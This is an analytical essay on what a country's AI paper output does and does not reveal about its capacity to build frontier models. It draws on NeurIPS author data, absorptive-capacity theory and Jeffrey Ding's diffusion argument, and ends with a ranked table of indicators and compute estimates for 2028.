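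National Business Daily, cited by TechNode, counted at least five core researchers who had left DeepSeek since the second half of 2025, including people who worked on base models and reasoning. If they joined other Chinese companies, China's paper count would barely change, but a different company might build the country's next leading model.

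## What does a country's research output signal, and what does it not?

A high paper count strongly suggests that a country has many people who can do AI research, but it is weak evidence that the country has the best AI model.

### Papers as a sign of talent

To get a paper into a leading conference, a doctoral student has to read the latest work, write training code, run experiments and answer reviewers' objections. A company can later teach someone with those skills to build large models.

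The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) traces more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, in 2025. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives comparable figures for 2019.

| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
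| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |

Sheehan and Zhuang put the 2022 shares at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China, so the trend is more certain than the exact numbers.

In 2025, 69 percent of authors with a Chinese first degree worked in China, where they made up about 96 percent of all authors (0.57 × 0.69 ÷ 0.41). By the same calculation, only about a third of authors working in the United States took their first degree there.

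Foreign researchers who reach the United States have tended to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. But one of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, so even a few departures can matter a great deal.

The inflow of AI talent to the country has shrunk by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. The Carnegie Endowment still counts a net gain of 2,145 researchers in its sample, but it compares where people took their first degree with where they work now. Its figure therefore includes decades of moves and would stay positive for years even if nobody else came.

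The Economist warns that NeurIPS may not represent the whole field. Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive companies. China's lead of seven percentage points at NeurIPS amounts to about 1,800 authors. The two countries would have been level if that many more researchers at American frontier companies had presented a paper. It is quite possible that secrecy kept them from doing so, since OpenAI and Anthropic each have thousands of employees. Unpublished work can't plausibly account for China's lead in total papers, however.

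Even an accurate count of researchers would measure a country's potential more than its present capability. A country with many researchers can build frontier models later if somebody pays for the chips and the training runs. A company can build a large data centre in a year or two, but a doctorate takes about five years, so a country that has chips but no researchers has to hire abroad or wait.

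A country can also lose the option to build models, because researchers emigrate or take jobs in finance, and their knowledge of language models goes out of date. According to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*, nearly half of China's AI researchers are still in education, compared with about 30 percent in the West. Many of these students haven't yet decided where to work or on what.

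### Learning from what others disclose

Research also helps a company use other people's discoveries. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mainly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. For example, they cite an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they had already learned another language, Pascal, partly because they understood what the programming concepts were for.

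In the model behind the idea, a firm's new knowledge in a given period is

own research + absorbed share × (spillover rate × rivals' research + research outside the industry)

The spillover rate is the proportion of rivals' research that leaks out. The share of available outside knowledge that a firm absorbs rises with the firm's own research. If 100 units of outside knowledge are available, a firm that does 10 units of research and can absorb 60 percent of that knowledge gains 70 units in total. A firm that does 2 units and can absorb 10 percent gains 12. The first firm does 8 more units of research and gains 58 more units of knowledge, 50 of them from others.

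*Innovation and Learning* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1989) showed that leaks of research findings to rivals can encourage research, since a firm that does no research of its own can't make much use of them. Economists had usually assumed that leaks discourage research, because rivals benefit without paying for it.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is an example of a partial leak. When OpenAI released it in September 2024, the company disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more time to think. It kept the details of the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek had published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics, seven months earlier. Its researchers could therefore understand the hints and already had working code to test them with, and DeepSeek released R1 four months after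 o1. A company without that background could have learned little more from the announcement than that the approach worked.

In the model, secrecy lowers the spillover rate, which leaves followers less to learn from. It also makes the remaining information harder to use, which makes a follower's own research more valuable. If American companies disclose less, the gap between followers that do serious research and those that don't should grow.

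Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, extend the idea of absorptive capacity from firms to countries to analyse why some economies catch up and others fall further behind. But a country's paper count is a crude measure of this capacity. Prior knowledge has to be related to the new discovery, so a thousand papers on face recognition would have helped little with o1. The knowledge also has to reach the company building the model. Cohen and Levinthal point out that an organisation's capacity is more than the sum of its members', because it depends on how well they pass knowledge to one another. One scientist who follows the literature isn't enough if nobody else in the company can understand their explanation.

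Companies can also learn to recognise useful new information without publishing. Cohen and Levinthal note that manufacturing experience helps a firm do this, and training large models probably does too. xAI, for example, published little but hired people who had learned to train such models at other laboratories.

### How widely a country uses AI

Many AI papers come from chemists, doctors and engineers who use AI models in their own work. These papers indicate how far AI has spread through a country's science, but they provide little evidence about who can build the best model.

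*Four Facts About U.S.-China AI Competition in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and Thompson, 2026) identifies papers from 2012 to 2024 that used foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. The study used language models to separate papers that used a foundation model from those that only cited or mentioned one. China and the United States together accounted for about 53 percent of the uses over the last five years. Their totals for those years were similar, but China was well ahead in 2024. China also led in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Fine-tuning often takes considerable data, expertise and compute.

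By 2024, the models in American papers were on average 2.2 times as large as those in Chinese papers. Papers that used larger models received more citations and appeared in more influential journals, but American papers had more impact even when the models were similar in size. This doesn't show that larger models made the science better, since well-funded groups can afford both larger models and better experiments. Size is also an imperfect measure of capability, because a new model can outperform an older one several times its size. Still, the study is evidence that Chinese researchers do more than use finished products.

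The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks that the spread of a technology matters more for national power than who invents it. Ding (2024), in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, applies this to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which have three features:

- They keep improving for a long time.
- They have uses in many industries.
- They pay off fully only after those industries make inventions of their own, as when factories reorganised around electric power.

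Ding's main historical case is the United States between 1870 and 1914. He argues that it rose by adapting machine tools to almost every branch of industry, not by dominating the new electrical and chemical industries. The spread of interchangeable parts helped its economy grow faster than Britain's or Germany's. Ding also thinks observers overestimated the postwar Soviet Union because they looked at its scientific breakthroughs and neglected how poorly it used them.

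Ding sees a similar weakness in China. For his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), he divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into measures of innovation and measures of diffusion. The innovation measures include the quality of a country's top three universities, and the diffusion measures include the links between universities and businesses.

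| Average world rank, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation indicators | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion indicators | 47.2 | 26.9 |

Ding uses papers to measure diffusion. He counted the universities with at least one researcher who published at a leading AI conference in 2020 or 2021, and found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. A country with many such universities can train competent AI engineers in many places, even if few of those engineers publish well-known research.

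If Ding is right, total paper counts and frontier rankings share a flaw, because both measure invention rather than adoption. A country whose best model is six months behind may still gain more from AI if its businesses adopt the technology sooner. Open-weight models strengthen this argument, since a factory can use one built in another country. Counting papers on applications comes closer to measuring adoption, but a paper on AI for crop disease doesn't mean that any farms use it.

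Much of Ding's evidence on China is old. His cloud computing figures are from 2018, and China's rank of 83rd in access to and use of digital technology comes from a 2017 report. Fortune (2026) quotes a recent view that China is winning partly because of "wider adoption of AI". Ding also told the Senate that Chinese language models were years behind, not months, which is no longer true. That mistake was about the frontier, so it doesn't refute his argument about diffusion.

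A stronger objection is that AI may differ from electricity because AI models could take over much of the work of AI research. If they did, the country with the best model could improve its models faster and extend its lead, so a head start of a few months would matter much more than it did in earlier industrial revolutions. Ding limits his argument to economic growth and says that being first may rightly take priority in assessing military power.

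### What papers leave out

A country's paper count doesn't show whether anyone there can train a very large model. Keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for three months means dealing with broken hardware and unstable training, and making expensive decisions about when to restart. People learn to do this on the job and seldom publish their failures.

A paper may list the chips used for one experiment, but not how many chips its authors' employer owns or how much money that employer can raise. Paper counts also leave out results that are kept secret. A national total combines the work of hospitals, universities and companies, so readers can't tell from it whether any one laboratory is strong enough to compete.

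CSET looks at patents, investment, company capabilities, market shares and governance as well as research output when it judges a country's standing. It advises analysts to be open about which data and methods they choose.

Which country leads depends on the field being counted. In CSET's data for 2018 to 2022, China published more highly cited AI papers than the United States, but the United States led in machine learning and natural language processing. Those two fields are more relevant to language models than AI as a whole.

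CSET also recommends checking how much of a country's research involves foreign partners. Across all sciences from 2010 to 2022, 33 percent of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, compared with 10 percent of its other papers. In AI, though, much of China's rise in highly cited papers came from work without foreign co-authors, so losing foreign partners might do less damage there than the figures for all sciences imply.

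### Could a country field a frontier model by December 2028?

This table lists indicators, most useful first, for an analyst in December 2026 judging whether a country could field a frontier model within two years.

| Rank | Indicator | What to look for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute under one organisation's control | Enough advanced chips for a frontier training run | National totals include chips that no single developer can use |
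| 2 | Past large training runs | A strong model from the past year | New companies have no record |
| 3 | Capital | Billions of dollars for one developer | Money may not buy chips under export controls |
| 4 | Experienced staff | A few hundred people, some with experience of large runs | They can leave quickly |
| 5 | Technical reports | Detailed, original methods that others have reproduced | Leading companies publish little |
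| 6 | Highly cited papers | Strength in language models and reinforcement learning | Citations also reward surveys and popular tools |
| 7 | Total papers | A large supply of future researchers | Most papers have nothing to do with large models |

The analyst first has to define success, because the best models will keep improving. An H100 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed for 100 days performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, so training a model with as much compute as xAI's Grok 3 in that time would take about 100,000 chips. This example assumes that today's best model needed that many, though its developer may well have used more, and that the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months.

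| Goal for December 2028 | H100-equivalents if frontier training compute grows 4.25-fold a year | If it grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Match the best model of December 2026 | 12,500 | 12,500 |
| Be six months behind the frontier | 520,000 | 235,000 |
| Match the frontier | 1.8 million | 625,000 |

After two years, matching today's best model would take an eighth of the compute, because the compute required would have halved three times. Matching the frontier of 2028 would take 50 to 144 times that amount. These figures cover only the final training run, so a developer would need more chips for experiments and for serving users.

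Compute comes first because a lack of it can rule out most countries at once. On these assumptions, no number of papers would let a developer with 5,000 chips reach the 2028 frontier. One organisation has to control the chips, since a hundred companies with 5,000 each can't easily train one model together.

A recent large training run is the best evidence that a developer can use its chips well, because it tests the staff, data, software and management together. It ranks below compute as a predictor because a developer with a good record can still run out of chips, and because xAI started with no track record and got near the frontier in about two years.

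Capital ranks third because two years is long enough to turn money into data centres and staff. Renting 520,000 chips for 100 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $2.5 billion. The number of startups is a poor measure of capital. Fortune reports that the United States funded 1,953 new AI companies in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, but a country needs only one company that can pay for that much computing. For a country under export controls, experienced staff should rank above capital, because extra money may not get it the chips.

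Staff generally matter less than capital because a rich company can hire them within months. An analyst should ask how many staff have worked on a large training run. Researchers who publish at conferences such as NeurIPS are useful recruits, but most have never had access to enough chips for a run that size.

Technical reports are the most informative publications because they describe what a specific developer has done. A report that gives the amount of data, the chip-hours and the training method also lets outsiders check whether its claims make sense. Readers can infer very little about a developer's ability from the lack of such a report, since the strongest American companies disclose few of these details.

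Highly cited papers can show that a country is strong in the relevant fields, but they often don't show whether the researchers work for a company that could use their expertise. Total paper counts are the weakest signal because they reflect the size of the whole research system. Many of the people who write those papers are students who won't graduate within two years, let alone gain experience with large models.

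Adding up the seven indicators would be misleading, because strength in one can't always make up for weakness in another. Only China and, by some counts, the United States publish more AI papers than India, but the Carnegie Endowment listed no Indian university or company among the top institutions for AI talent in 2022 or 2025, and India apparently produced no notable models in 2025. South Korea publishes far fewer papers but has a better chance of building a leading model. It had eight notable models in 2025 by Stanford HAI's revised count (five in the first version), and KAIST, a university in Daejeon, ranks third in the world for producing top AI researchers. Funding would be harder, since private investment in South Korean AI companies totaled $1.8 billion in 2025, less than the estimated cost of that one training run. The government or a large company such as Samsung would probably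 have to pay.

China already has developers with recent large training runs, strong staff and detailed technical reports, so it is reasonable to expect a Chinese model about six months behind the frontier in 2028. Matching the frontier is much less likely unless one Chinese organisation gets control of far more chips.

The number of researchers a country trains now would rank much higher in a ten-year prediction. By 2036, companies will have replaced today's chips several times, and investors can move their money in a few weeks, but today's doctoral students will be in mid-career.
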